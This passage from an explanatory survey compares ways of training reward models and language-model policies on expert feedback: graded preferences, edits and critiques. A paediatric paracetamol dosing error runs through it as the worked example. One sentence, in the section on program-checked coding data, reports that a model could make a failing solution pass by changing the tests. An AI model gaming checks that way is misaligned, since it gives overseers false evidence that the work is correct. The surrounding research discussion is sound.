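| Loss | Setting for "much better" | Loss at gap 1 | Correction at gap 1 | Correction at gap 5 |
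| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | None | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Margin | m = 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Scaled | m = 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Soft label | p = 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Ordinal | Top grade starts at 2.5 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

**Margin loss** comes from Meta's work on Llama 2. According to Afsharrad and colleagues, Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades running from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". A margin of 3 shifts the loss curve by 3, so a reward gap of 4 gets the correction that a gap of 1 would get under the plain loss. Training therefore pushes strongly graded pairs further apart. However, a gap no longer translates directly into the chance that someone prefers one answer, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model.

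*HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced **scaled loss**, which has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data. It doesn't require any particular gap between the two responses' rewards. It mainly changes which judgements prevail when they conflict. Suppose one expert says B is much better than C, and two others say C is slightly better than B. The plain loss would favour C by two votes to one, while the scaled loss counts the first expert's vote three times and favours B by three to two.

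Wang and colleagues argue that the margin loss can damage a reward model by giving a high loss, such as the 2.13 above, to a pair the model already orders correctly. But the correction on that pair still widens the gap in the right direction, so any damage would have to come indirectly, from changes that help this pair and hurt others. Their other argument seems stronger. Annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs, and the scaled loss gives those pairs less weight.

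**Soft labels** replace "B won" with a probability that B is better. Afsharrad and colleagues trace this version to Apple's foundation models and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values. The score gaps that best fit these probabilities are about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, respectively. If the gap grows beyond the best fit, the correction turns negative and pulls the two scores back together.

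A soft label makes more sense as a measure of confidence than as a measure of the size of a difference. Using it for size treats a large difference as if it were a widely agreed one. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer with its spelling corrected, for example, but the improvement is small.

Afsharrad and colleagues propose **ordinal regression**, which uses thresholds to divide reward gaps into one range per grade. If "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, a pair with that grade and a gap of 1 is in the middle of the range and needs no correction, while a gap of 5 is too wide and training narrows it. The top grade has no upper limit. Plain, margin and scaled losses never narrow the gap on a correctly ordered pair, even if the expert thought the difference was slight.

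The method learns the thresholds from the data along with the rewards, so the distance between "better" and "much better" can differ from the distance between "slightly better" and "better". But if every training pair falls in the right range, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss further. To stop them growing forever, the method adds a penalty on large thresholds, $\lambda\lVert\zeta\rVert^2$.

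### Why finer grades could save data

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give a statistical reason to collect grades. They treat each label as a noisy estimate of the share of people who prefer one answer to the other, and assume labels are right on average whatever scale people use.

The lay summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (ICML 2025) explains the idea using the example of a tied comparison. An annotator who thinks two answers are equally good but has to choose one adds noise to the data. If "tied" is an option, she can give an accurate label.

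The same thing happens when the two answers aren't tied. If 80% of people prefer one answer, binary labels scored 1 and 0 average 0.8 and have a variance of 0.16. If labelers can also choose a tie, scored 0.5, the average can still be 0.8 with 60% of labels "better" and 40% "tied", and the variance falls to 0.06. With five grades scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, it can fall to 0.01. A trainer would then need 16 times as many binary labels as five-grade labels to estimate this preference equally well.

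That is the best case, because if annotators ignored the middle grades and always chose an extreme, their labels could have the same average and be no better than binary ones. A reward model also learns from many different pairs rather than repeated labels on one. For that setting, Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels lower the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, but this isn't an estimate of how many labels a particular project would save.

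Their experiments agree with the theory. Across binary, three-level, five-level and exact-probability labels, finer labels produced more accurate reward models, both on data like the training data and on different data. Including some tied pairs also helped, with the total number of pairs fixed. This suggests that *HelpSteer2-Preference* may have lost useful information by discarding its near-zero pairs, although many of those came from disagreement rather than a shared view that the answers were equal.

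The assumption about averages is a problem for expert feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. A paediatrician has no special knowledge of what the population prefers, and the population might well prefer answer A. The instruction would need to refer to other paediatricians, and even then the ratings would measure agreement among them rather than the size of the error.

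### Evidence from trained reward models

Wang and colleagues compared three losses on the same 6,766 training pairs, using a 70-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs in which the better answer is known, the plain loss scored 91.5, the margin loss 91.5 and the scaled loss 92.7. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, in the same order.

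These differences are small, and they are harder to trust because the researchers picked each model's best checkpoint by its RewardBench score. The plain loss also did best of the first three on reasoning, scoring 97.9 against 96.0 for the scaled loss.

The effect on finished policies was smaller still. Wang and colleagues also used the three losses in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, where another language model judges answers to 500 difficult requests, the policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with a margin of error of about 3 points, so using the grades made no detectable difference to the quality of answers on this benchmark.

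Afsharrad and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two datasets and two benchmarks. The symmetric version of their ordinal method, in which "B much better than A" mirrors "A much better than B", had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations. The scaled loss did better than the margin loss in 7 combinations and worse in 5, so it didn't repeat the clear advantage it had in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

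One of their robustness tests gives an idea of how much the exact grade matters. They moved every training label up or down by one grade at random, so "slightly better" became either "better" or a tie. The average on RewardBench was 0.846, against 0.843 with the original labels. With 75% of labels moved, it was 0.808. Moving more labels did not consistently lower the average, which suggests that differences of three or four points can arise by chance. Many of the gaps between methods are no larger than that.

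Moving a label by one grade never reversed the preferred answer, so approximate grades seem to work about as well as exact ones for deciding which answer is better. Replacing half the labels with random ones, which often reversed the preference, lowered the average to 0.757.

The ordinal method is clearly better than the other graded losses at predicting the grade itself. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to finished reward models trained with the other graded losses, and the best reached 16.1% for the exact grade and 48.7% within one grade. If a reward model has learned only the order of the answers, thresholds fitted afterwards can't easily recover the sizes of the gaps between them.

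### Are the mistakes really smaller?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model once with the plain loss and once with the ordinal loss, then looked at the RewardBench pairs that each version put in the wrong order.

| | Plain loss | Ordinal loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 433 | 282 |
| Mean error margin | 3.827 | 0.501 |
| Largest error margin | About 20 | About 2.5 |

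The error margin is the reward of the worse answer minus the reward of the better one. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model's mistakes are 87% less severe and occur mostly on ambiguous pairs.

The error counts can be compared fairly because rescaling a model's rewards doesn't change the order of any pair, but the margins are in raw reward units, and the two models may not share a scale. The ordinal method penalizes large thresholds, which also keeps its rewards small. The paper describes no such limit for the plain loss, which can keep widening the gaps between rewards on pairs the model already ranks correctly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the rewards of the best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

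Multiplying all the ordinal model's rewards by 7.6 would give it the same mean error margin as the plain model without changing any rankings. The largest error is also about five times the mean in both models, as we would expect if they differed mainly in scale. This doesn't rule out a real improvement. A better test would divide each model's error margins by its typical reward gap on pairs it ranks correctly, or check how often each model is right at a given level of confidence.

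The scale of the rewards matters less for some kinds of reinforcement learning than for others. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group, so multiplying all the rewards by 7.6 would leave the advantages almost unchanged. The policy would benefit if the bad answers in a group scored well below the good ones relative to that spread, which the raw margins don't measure.

### What Llama 3 suggests about margins

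Meta's later practice is evidence against margins. For Llama 3, Meta reportedly removed the margin term from the reward model's loss because it helped less as the amount of preference data grew. This is plausible because, if people disagree more often about close pairs than about clear ones, many plain comparisons together already contain some information about the size of each gap.

But Meta still used grades to choose which pairs went into training. Liu and colleagues report that Llama 3's annotators chose among four levels, and that Meta treated "significantly better" and "better" alike and discarded pairs with weaker preferences. On Llama 2's scale, the remaining pairs would have had margins of only 3 or 2, leaving a margin term little to distinguish.

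So Llama 3 is good evidence that a fixed margin adds little when a company has a great deal of data and can discard the close comparisons. It didn't test scaled losses or learned thresholds, and we can infer little from it about expert data, where there may be only a few thousand judgements and each one is expensive.

### Turning severity into rewards for each word

A trainer can also penalize each error according to its severity, without comparing two answers. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) did this for translation in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. They begin with two translations that both score 70 overall, one with several minor errors and the other with major errors that could make it hard to understand. Training on the overall score alone would treat the two alike.

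Their method works as follows:

1. The policy translates a passage.
2. xCOMET, an automatic quality metric, marks the errors and grades each one as minor, major or critical.
3. A severity map converts each grade into a number, with another number for correct text.
4. Every token in a marked error receives that error's number as its reward, and the update treats each token separately.

Policies trained this way translated better than the baselines in automatic and human evaluations, and their average reward rose steadily during training. Ramos and colleagues also found that the standard MQM weights needed adjusting and designed a new map. Weights that suit ranking finished translations don't necessarily suit training.

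This is only indirect evidence that expert grades of magnitude help. The grades came from a metric instead of translators, and they mix magnitude with effects on the reader, as MQM grades do. Rewarding each token also adds information about where the errors are, which helped on its own in the toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues, so severity may explain only part of the improvement.

Still, grades could fix a problem with the typed rewards that Wu and colleagues used, which gave answer A a total of 1.4 despite its false dose. If a major factual error counted five times as much, the dose sentence would score 0.3 − 2.5 = −2.2 and the whole answer would score −0.6.

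Giving every token in an error the full penalty also makes longer errors count for more. If the penalty per token is 1 for minor errors and 5 for major ones, a clumsy phrase of ten tokens and a wrong dose of two tokens would both receive a total penalty of 10. Dividing each penalty by the number of tokens in the error would keep the error's length from affecting the total.

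## Direction of the fix

The paediatrician gives the direction of the fix for answer A when she says to multiply 15 mg by the child's 10 kg and write 150 mg. With a dose, the magnitude of the error nearly determines the direction, because "ten times too high" implies dividing by ten. But if she grades the omission in answer C as "major", nobody can tell from the grade what to add.

*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes fantasy and adventure. One system recommends finance books, and another recommends fantasy novels the reader has already finished. Both may get the same low reward, but the first needs to change genre, while the second needs to find new titles in the same genre.

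### Four ways to state a fix

An expert can state a fix more or less completely. The table runs from the least specific form to the most specific.

| Form | What the paediatrician writes about answer A | What she leaves to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the requirement | "The dose has to fit the child's weight." | Finding the dose per kilogram, doing the sum and correcting the text |
| Suggesting a change | "Multiply 15 mg by 10 kg." | Doing the sum and correcting the text |
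| Editing the answer | She replaces "1,500 mg" with "150 mg". | Nothing, for this answer |
| Writing a new answer | She writes a complete reply in her own words. | Nothing, for this answer |

If the expert writes a new answer, it specifies both the dose and the wording, but it doesn't show which part of answer A was wrong. If she edits answer A instead, her changes show which part was wrong, because she leaves the rest as it was.

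The more specific forms of feedback aren't always more useful for training. Her edited number suits only this child's weight, while the calculation carries over to other children. So an expert who edits an answer should add a sentence explaining why she made the change, which takes only a few more seconds.

### Why a score has no direction

Reinforcement learning from scores makes the answers the policy samples more or less likely. Suppose the policy nearly always writes 1,500 mg and writes 150 mg once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that 150 mg appears in a group of eight answers is about 0.08%. If all eight get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them.

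Scores that reflect the size of the error help if the wrong answers vary, because the policy can move gradually towards the right dose over many updates. But the score doesn't show that the dose should be divided by ten. When training makes 1,500 mg less likely, most of the lost probability goes to other answers that were already likely, whether or not they are right.

The policy might still learn the calculation from other questions. If it sometimes calculates doses correctly for other children, rewarding those answers could make 150 mg more likely here. But learning is slow if success is rare on every question. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a simplified policy that succeeds in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its attempts, reliably estimating even one component of the update can take on the order of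 $1/\varepsilon$ attempts. That would be 10,000 attempts in the paracetamol example.

### Edits as preference pairs

The simplest way to train on direction is to pair the original answer with the edited one and mark the edited one as preferred. The pair can be used with the standard Bradley-Terry loss or with DPO. Answers A and B differ in dose, spelling and tone, so a reward model could fit the preference for B by rewarding any of these differences. Pairing answer A with its edited version leaves dose as the only difference.

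Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, used such pairs to train a reward model that scores every token. The reward for a whole answer of $T$ tokens is the average

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

If the edited and original answers have the same length, and the unchanged tokens keep the same rewards, those tokens cancel when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's:

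$$R(y_{\text{edited}}) - R(y_{\text{original}}) \approx \frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_{t \in U} r_t^{\text{edited}} - \sum_{t \in U} r_t^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the set of changed positions. For answer A, only the dose terms remain in the loss, so training raises the reward for "150" and lowers the reward for "1,500". The cancellation is less exact when an edit adds text. Inserting the daily limit into answer C would make it longer, so the loss would also depend slightly on the rewards of words the expert didn't change.

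To test this, Xu and colleagues took the less preferred answers from an existing dataset and had the language model Claude-2 improve them with minimal edits. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs and compared its answers with those of a fixed reference model. With ordinary preference training, the model won 46.5% of comparisons. Training on the edited pairs with one reward per answer raised this to 51.2%, and adding token-level rewards raised it to 51.6%. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points, so the edited pairs account for almost all of the detectable gain. The token-level rewards did shorten reinforcement learning, though, from four hours to two.

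A version of Claude also judged the comparisons, so some of the gain may come from the policy learning Claude's style through the edits. A human evaluation would be more convincing.

An annotator can also edit the better answer in a pair. Meta reportedly did this for some of the preference data behind Llama 3, ranking the edited answer above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. For the parent's question, answer C with the daily limit added would rank above C, and C would rank above A. From the extra comparison, the reward model could learn that C still lacked something, which it couldn't learn from the choice of C over A.

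### Corrections by professional translators

Professional translators routinely correct machine output, so translation companies have large stores of expert edits. Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) used such edits at the software company SAP in *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*. The company's dictionary lists 27 German translations of "transfer", including separate words for handing over goods, sending data and redirecting a phone call. The researchers collected 123,518 English-to-German examples in which the machine had used one dictionary term and the translator had replaced it with another.

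Training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the corrected translations raised the rate at which it chose the translator's term from 36.1% to 53.7%. The researchers then compared other training methods, some of which used the machine's rejected term as well as the translator's. The best combination reached 56.3%, a statistically significant improvement, with no significant loss in general translation quality.

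Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating corrected text. Further imitation training that counted only the term reached 56.1% term accuracy, almost as good as the best combination, but general quality fell. The rejected terms added little to term accuracy, though the extra objectives may have helped the model maintain the quality of the rest of the sentence.

A prompted model, GPT-4.1, chose the right term less often when given the dictionary (37.1% of the time, down from 43.5%), although it used a permitted term more often (98.2%, up from 86.9%). The dictionary listed the permitted terms but didn't show which one suited the sentence. Translators also vary in the terms they choose, so the highest achievable score is probably well below 100%.

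### What an edit inherits

Editors tend to keep whatever they can. If the paediatrician corrects only the dose in answer A, she keeps the rest of its wording, including sentences she would never have written. Training on her edit as an ideal answer would reinforce those sentences too.

This problem grows when the policy improves faster than the data. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a stronger 120-billion-parameter model on human edits of translations from older systems. In the English-to-Hindi data, 55.3% of the edited translations were closer in wording to the old system's output, and 23.7% were closer to the new model's. The edited translations were often worse overall than the new model's own, but they corrected stylistic faults that it still had.

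The researchers' solution was to learn from the contrast between the old translation and the edit without imitating either. The main part of their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ mostly measure how much more likely the edit and the old translation have become since training began. At the start both are zero, and the loss pushes down only the old translation. As a gap opens between them, it begins to push down the edit as well. A second term penalizes the policy if the translation it would originally have written becomes less likely, and a further adjustment takes account of how far its predictions have shifted at each token.

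The table shows the change in the percentage of Hindi translations that passed an automatic judge's checks, in points.

| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating the edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| StalePO without the token-level part | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |

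Professional translators checked 2,000 of the translations and found a similar overall gain (13.8 points) but a 3.5-point loss in accuracy. The policy had learned to favor simple, conversational wording and sometimes simplified where it shouldn't have. In medical answers, the loss in accuracy would outweigh the gain in style.

Dhaipule and colleagues recommend imitation when the edits are better than the policy's answers. The paediatrician's edit is a good target if the current policy still writes 1,500 mg. But if the policy already writes the right dose and she is correcting last year's answers, a trainer should check whether her edits are still an improvement before imitating them.

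### Training on answers revised after a critique

The expert can write a critique and let a model revise the answer, rather than editing it herself. Scheurer and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of this method in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. A model revises its answer after reading feedback, and training then makes the model more likely to give the improved answer to the original question.

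In a controlled test where models had to remove particular words from a text, only models with 175 billion parameters used the feedback accurately. On summarization, combining the method with binary preferences brought a GPT-3 model roughly to human level. Training on the model's own revisions also worked better than training on human-written summaries, even though the human summaries were higher quality. The researchers suggest that revisions are easier for a model to imitate. If so, a complete answer in the paediatrician's own words may be a worse training example than the model's answer with her correction applied.

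Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, trained separate models to give feedback and to apply it. They recruited more than 7,000 annotators, and those who worked on science and code needed relevant qualifications or experience. The process had these steps:

1. Three to five annotators wrote feedback on each answer, in 2 to 10 sentences, and the researchers kept the three comments that agreed most about how helpful the answer was.
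2. Other annotators edited the answer according to that feedback and summarized their changes. The researchers left out answers that needed no changes or a complete rewrite.
3. One 70-billion-parameter model learned to write the feedback, from comments on about 82,000 answers.
4. Another learned to make the edits, from about 14,500 edited answers.

Early on, annotators often ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers had those answers edited again and kept the bad edits as negative examples. They also needed unchanged answers as negative examples, because the edit model at first returned about 30% of answers unchanged. Human edits keep most of the original words, so a model can easily get a low training loss by copying everything. Reinforcement learning with a reward model that scored good edits above bad or missing ones stopped the copying.

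On Arena Hard, the test of difficult requests, feedback and editing raised one model's score from 62.4 to 74.8 and a stronger model's from 85.0 to 87.0. For the stronger model, the researchers also trained an editor that received no feedback. It scored 84.5, while a similarly trained editor with feedback scored 86.4. On a benchmark of easier requests, the editor without feedback scored higher, at 67.4 compared with 64.4. Feedback seems to help mainly when the fault is hard to find, although the differences on Arena Hard are close to the margins of error.

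A larger version of the system drafted several answers, applied more feedback and used a reward model to choose the best result. Human annotators compared its answers with the stronger model's ordinary answers on 44 valid prompts. They preferred the system's answer on 16, the ordinary one on 7, and neither on 21. If the system made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

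The system writes feedback and edits every time someone asks a question, so Wang and colleagues also trained models to write its final answers directly. This raised the stronger model's score from 85.0 to 88.4 and the weaker model's from 62.4 to 88.8. The stronger model had written the first drafts, so much of the weaker model's gain could come from imitating a better model. The stronger model's gain may also come partly from choosing among drafts, because choosing the best of 16 ordinary answers scored 88.5 without any feedback.

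When a program can check an answer, it can also supply the critique. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the model produced coding data by writing a solution and tests, receiving any error messages and revising its work. Only exchanges that finally passed every check went into training. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. Training the largest model on its own unchecked answers had not helped, and sometimes made it worse. The check wasn't perfect, since the model could make a failing solution pass by changing the tests.

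### Getting it right on the first attempt

Parents need a correct dose in the first answer, when no paediatrician is there to comment. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts doesn't guarantee this. The policy can learn to write 1,500 mg, read the critique and then write 150 mg, without becoming more likely to start with 150 mg.

Song and colleagues address this with a method that trains the first attempt on the second:

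1. The policy answers the question.
2. Another model writes a critique.
3. The policy reads the critique and answers again.
4. Training changes the probability of the second answer as a response to the original question alone, without the critique.

The size of the change depends on

$$A_i = R(x, y_i') - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_j)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_i'$ is a second answer, and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the first answers. The comparison with first answers is important. Suppose four first answers say 1,500 mg and score 0, and after the critique all four say 150 mg and score 1. Comparing the second answers with one another would give advantages of zero, just when the critique had worked perfectly. Comparing them with the first answers gives each an advantage of 1.

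The same study tested a second method, feedback modelling, which trains the policy to predict the critique as well as to answer. Predicting "the dose ignores the child's weight" is meant to teach the policy something about doses even when none of its attempts succeeds.

An 8-billion-parameter model learned from critiques written by a model about thirty times its size. The table shows the smaller model's scores on first attempts, without critiques. Scores on LitBench, a test of story writing, range from 1 to 10, and the other scores are percentages.

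| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | First attempt trained on second | Feedback modelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

On the logic puzzles, two-attempt GRPO had the same kind of critiques as the new methods but did no better than one-attempt GRPO. On Binary Matrix, it learned nearly as much as the new methods did. The gains in mathematics were much smaller.

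The content of the critiques also mattered. When the researchers replaced each critique with just a one-sentence verdict on whether the answer was correct, training the first attempt on the second worked less well. But the critic was much more capable than the policy, so some of the improvement may have come from facts or solution steps in its critiques. That wouldn't be a drawback with a paediatrician, because the trainer wants to pass on her knowledge.

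### Rereading the same answer

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid writing a second answer. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses one model as both student and teacher. The student answers the question. The teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its prompt, and it goes through the student's answer, estimating how likely each possible next token is now. Training moves the student's estimates towards the teacher's. The advantage of a token $v$ at position $t$ is

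$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $f$ is the feedback, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $\pi$ is the model's probability. To simplify, treat each dose as one token. Suppose the student gives "1,500" a probability of 80% and "150" a probability of 1%. After reading "use 15 mg/kg", the teacher gives them 4% and 90%. The advantages are about −3.0 for "1,500" and +4.5 for "150". The reassuring opening gets an advantage near zero if the feedback doesn't change its probability.

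This solves the problem with scores described earlier, because training can raise the probability of a dose that the policy didn't sample. But the method compares the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position and groups the rest together, so a dose outside those 100 gets less specific guidance.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. It still beat GRPO when all the advantages in an answer were averaged into one number. So the feedback helped even without information about where the error was, and it helped most with that information.

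Error messages alone did not produce the full gain. In a shorter comparison, training reached 39.9% with only the error output, 42.6% with only a correct solution from the policy's other attempts, and 48.3% with both. An error message can show that a program divided by zero without showing what it should have done, much as "wrong dose" leaves out the calculation.

SDPO can also make progress before the policy has ever succeeded. On nine very hard problems, with up to 2,750 attempts each, it found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in a long conversation. The teacher had no success at the start on most of the hard problems tested, so it could improve the student's attempts before it could solve the problem itself.

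The method depends on the model understanding the feedback. SDPO helped larger models more and did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. That fits what Scheurer and colleagues found in 2023, although an 8-billion-parameter model can now benefit from feedback on some tasks.

### Wrong fixes and narrow ones

If the paediatrician misreads the child's weight as 20 kg, she will recommend 300 mg in her critique. SDPO has no separate score to check the feedback against, so it would then train the policy to write 300 mg. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that misleading feedback may prevent the model from learning. They also tried mixing in GRPO's advantages, which helped a very small model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one. Their feedback came from running code, though, and the mixture might be more useful when feedback is less reliable.

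The method that trains first attempts on second ones is partly protected from wrong critiques because it scores the second answer. If a formulary check gives 300 mg a score of 0, the wrong critique can't give that answer a positive advantage. A formulary can check the dose, but no such check exists for whether a parent needs to know the daily limit. That score would have to come from a reward model that learned from experts and might share their mistakes.

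A correct fix can still be too narrow, so a trainer needs corrections for children of different weights, preferably with the calculation. Even then, the lesson may not carry over to other subjects. After SDPO training on code, the model's average on tests of other abilities fell from 43.5 to 42.4, a slightly smaller drop than with GRPO. But a policy that Song and colleagues trained only on stories scored 6.71 on a broader writing test, compared with 5.92 after one-attempt GRPO.

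There is much less evidence about critiques from experts. In these 2026 experiments on learning from critiques, the feedback came from language models or from running code. GPT-4o wrote the critiques for *MulFeRL* (2026), another such method, and Chen and colleagues used a language model to simulate customers. *HelpSteer3* and the translation studies relied more on human feedback and edits, but they used fixed datasets.

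A paediatrician couldn't easily replace the automatic critics, because these methods need feedback on new answers throughout training. A run that sampled 64 answers at each of 100 steps would need up to 6,400 critiques, and her comments on earlier answers might not apply to new ones. A feedback model like the one in *HelpSteer3* could learn from her comments and write the rest. She would then need to check a sample of its critiques, because a consistent mistake, such as using the adult dose limit for children, would affect far more answers than a slip of her own.

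## Stakes, or what the error would cost

The paediatrician rated the stakes of answer A as high because of what a parent might do with it. The stakes of an error are its expected cost to the people it affects. For one kind of harm, that cost is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{stakes} = P(\text{someone acts on the error}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{they act}) \times \text{size of the harm}$$

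If an error could cause several kinds of harm, we calculate the product for each and add them up. The sizes need a common unit, so somebody has to choose a value for each harm. Here we arbitrarily count a day of ordinary illness as 1 and serious liver injury as 1,000.

### The cost of answers A, B and C

Most parents probably wouldn't follow answer A, which calls for 60 ml of syrup, but parents do give tenfold overdoses. *Be Careful, Mom and Doc* describes a mother in Hong Kong who missed the decimal point on a label and three times gave her baby 15 ml of paracetamol instead of 1.5 ml. The baby, who weighed 8.16 kg, received about 1,440 mg in total, developed vomiting and diarrhea, and was taken to an emergency department.

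The chance of harm is also uncertain. *Therapeutic misadventure with paracetamol in children* links toxicity to a single dose of 150 mg/kg, the figure answer A recommends. The Perth guideline uses 200 mg/kg. According to *A clinical and safety review of paracetamol and ibuprofen in children*, a threshold has been hard to establish, partly because people don't accurately remember how much they gave.

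For answer C, suppose the parent gives 150 mg every four hours, day and night. That makes six doses, or 90 mg/kg, a day. *Paracetamol as a toxic substance for children* lists repeated doses of more than 75 mg/kg a day as dangerous for children under six. But for harm to follow, the parent would have to keep this up and also miss the limit on the packet. Answer B's spelling might lead a few parents to distrust it and spend some time looking elsewhere.

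The probabilities in this table are invented. In the last row, a character in a novel gives a child answer A's dose.

| Error and use | Chance that someone acts on it | Chance of harm if they do | Size of harm | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's dose, to a parent | 10% | 20% | 1,000 | 20 |
| C's omission, to a parent | 2% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| B's spelling, to a parent | 10% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
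| A's dose, in a novel | 0.001% | 20% | 1,000 | 0.002 |

The error in answer A is 100 times as harmful as the one in C and 2,000 times as harmful as the one in B. If the paediatrician is wrong by a factor of ten about any one of these numbers, A's error is still at least ten times as harmful as C's. So rough estimates are enough to rank these errors, though not to say exactly how much worse one is than another.

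The error is just as large in the novel, but its expected harm per reader is 10,000 times lower. That is less than the harm from B's spelling mistakes, so an editor could reasonably correct the novel's spelling first.

### Who is asking, and what for

An expert who sees only an answer's text can judge the size of an error but has to guess at its stakes. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much that guess can matter. They collected answers from three leading models to questions about health and money, and asked professionals to invent users with low, medium and high vulnerability. The language model o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, based on the likelihood and severity of harm.

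The answers averaged about 5, or "safe", when rated without a user profile, but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when rated with the profile of a highly vulnerable user. They stayed at 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability. Adding up to five facts about the user to the question narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even when professionals had picked the most relevant facts.

The exact scores may be unreliable, because Kempermann and colleagues didn't formally validate o3's ratings against human ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) also found language models unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, though better with overt harms such as violence. That is a reason to have experts rate the stakes where possible, and to give them the context they need.

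*Therapeutic misadventure with paracetamol in children* lists repeated vomiting, dehydration and long periods without food among the conditions in which a much lower dose may cause harm. Answer C's omission therefore matters more for a child who has been vomiting all day. It matters less if a hospital nurse is asking, since the nurse probably has a chart showing the limit.

Experts can record the context themselves. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 law and finance questions collected from 182 professionals. Experts labelled each question with the decision it would inform and the economic consequence of a right or wrong answer, such as avoiding a fine or reducing funding costs. A separate label marked purely educational questions with no direct economic consequence. A wrong filing deadline could lose a client's case but might only mislead a student.

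### Harm from acting and harm from leaving something out

The largest effort to have experts grade harm of this sort is NOHARM, a medical benchmark built from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, *First, do NOHARM*). It covers 100 cases and lists 4,249 things a doctor might plausibly do in them, such as order a test or start a drug. Three physicians rated each one independently, producing 12,747 annotations.

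The physicians used a single 9-point scale to judge both whether the doctor should take an action and how much harm the wrong choice could cause.

| Rating | Should the doctor do it? | Harm from the wrong choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9, 8, 7 | Yes | Severe, moderate or mild harm from omission |
| 6, 5, 4 | Unclear | No grade |
| 3, 2, 1 | No | Mild, moderate or severe harm from commission |

Commission means recommending something harmful, as answer A does, and omission means leaving out something the patient needs, as answer C does. On this scale, a paediatrician might rate "tell the parent to give 1,500 mg" 1 and "state the daily limit" 8.

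Combining the two judgements saves time but loses some information. A dangerous treatment whose benefits roughly equal its risks would get a 5, and so might a harmless but useless vitamin. The grades also leave out the chance that someone acts on the advice, because they describe what could happen if a doctor followed an answer as though it were a complete plan.

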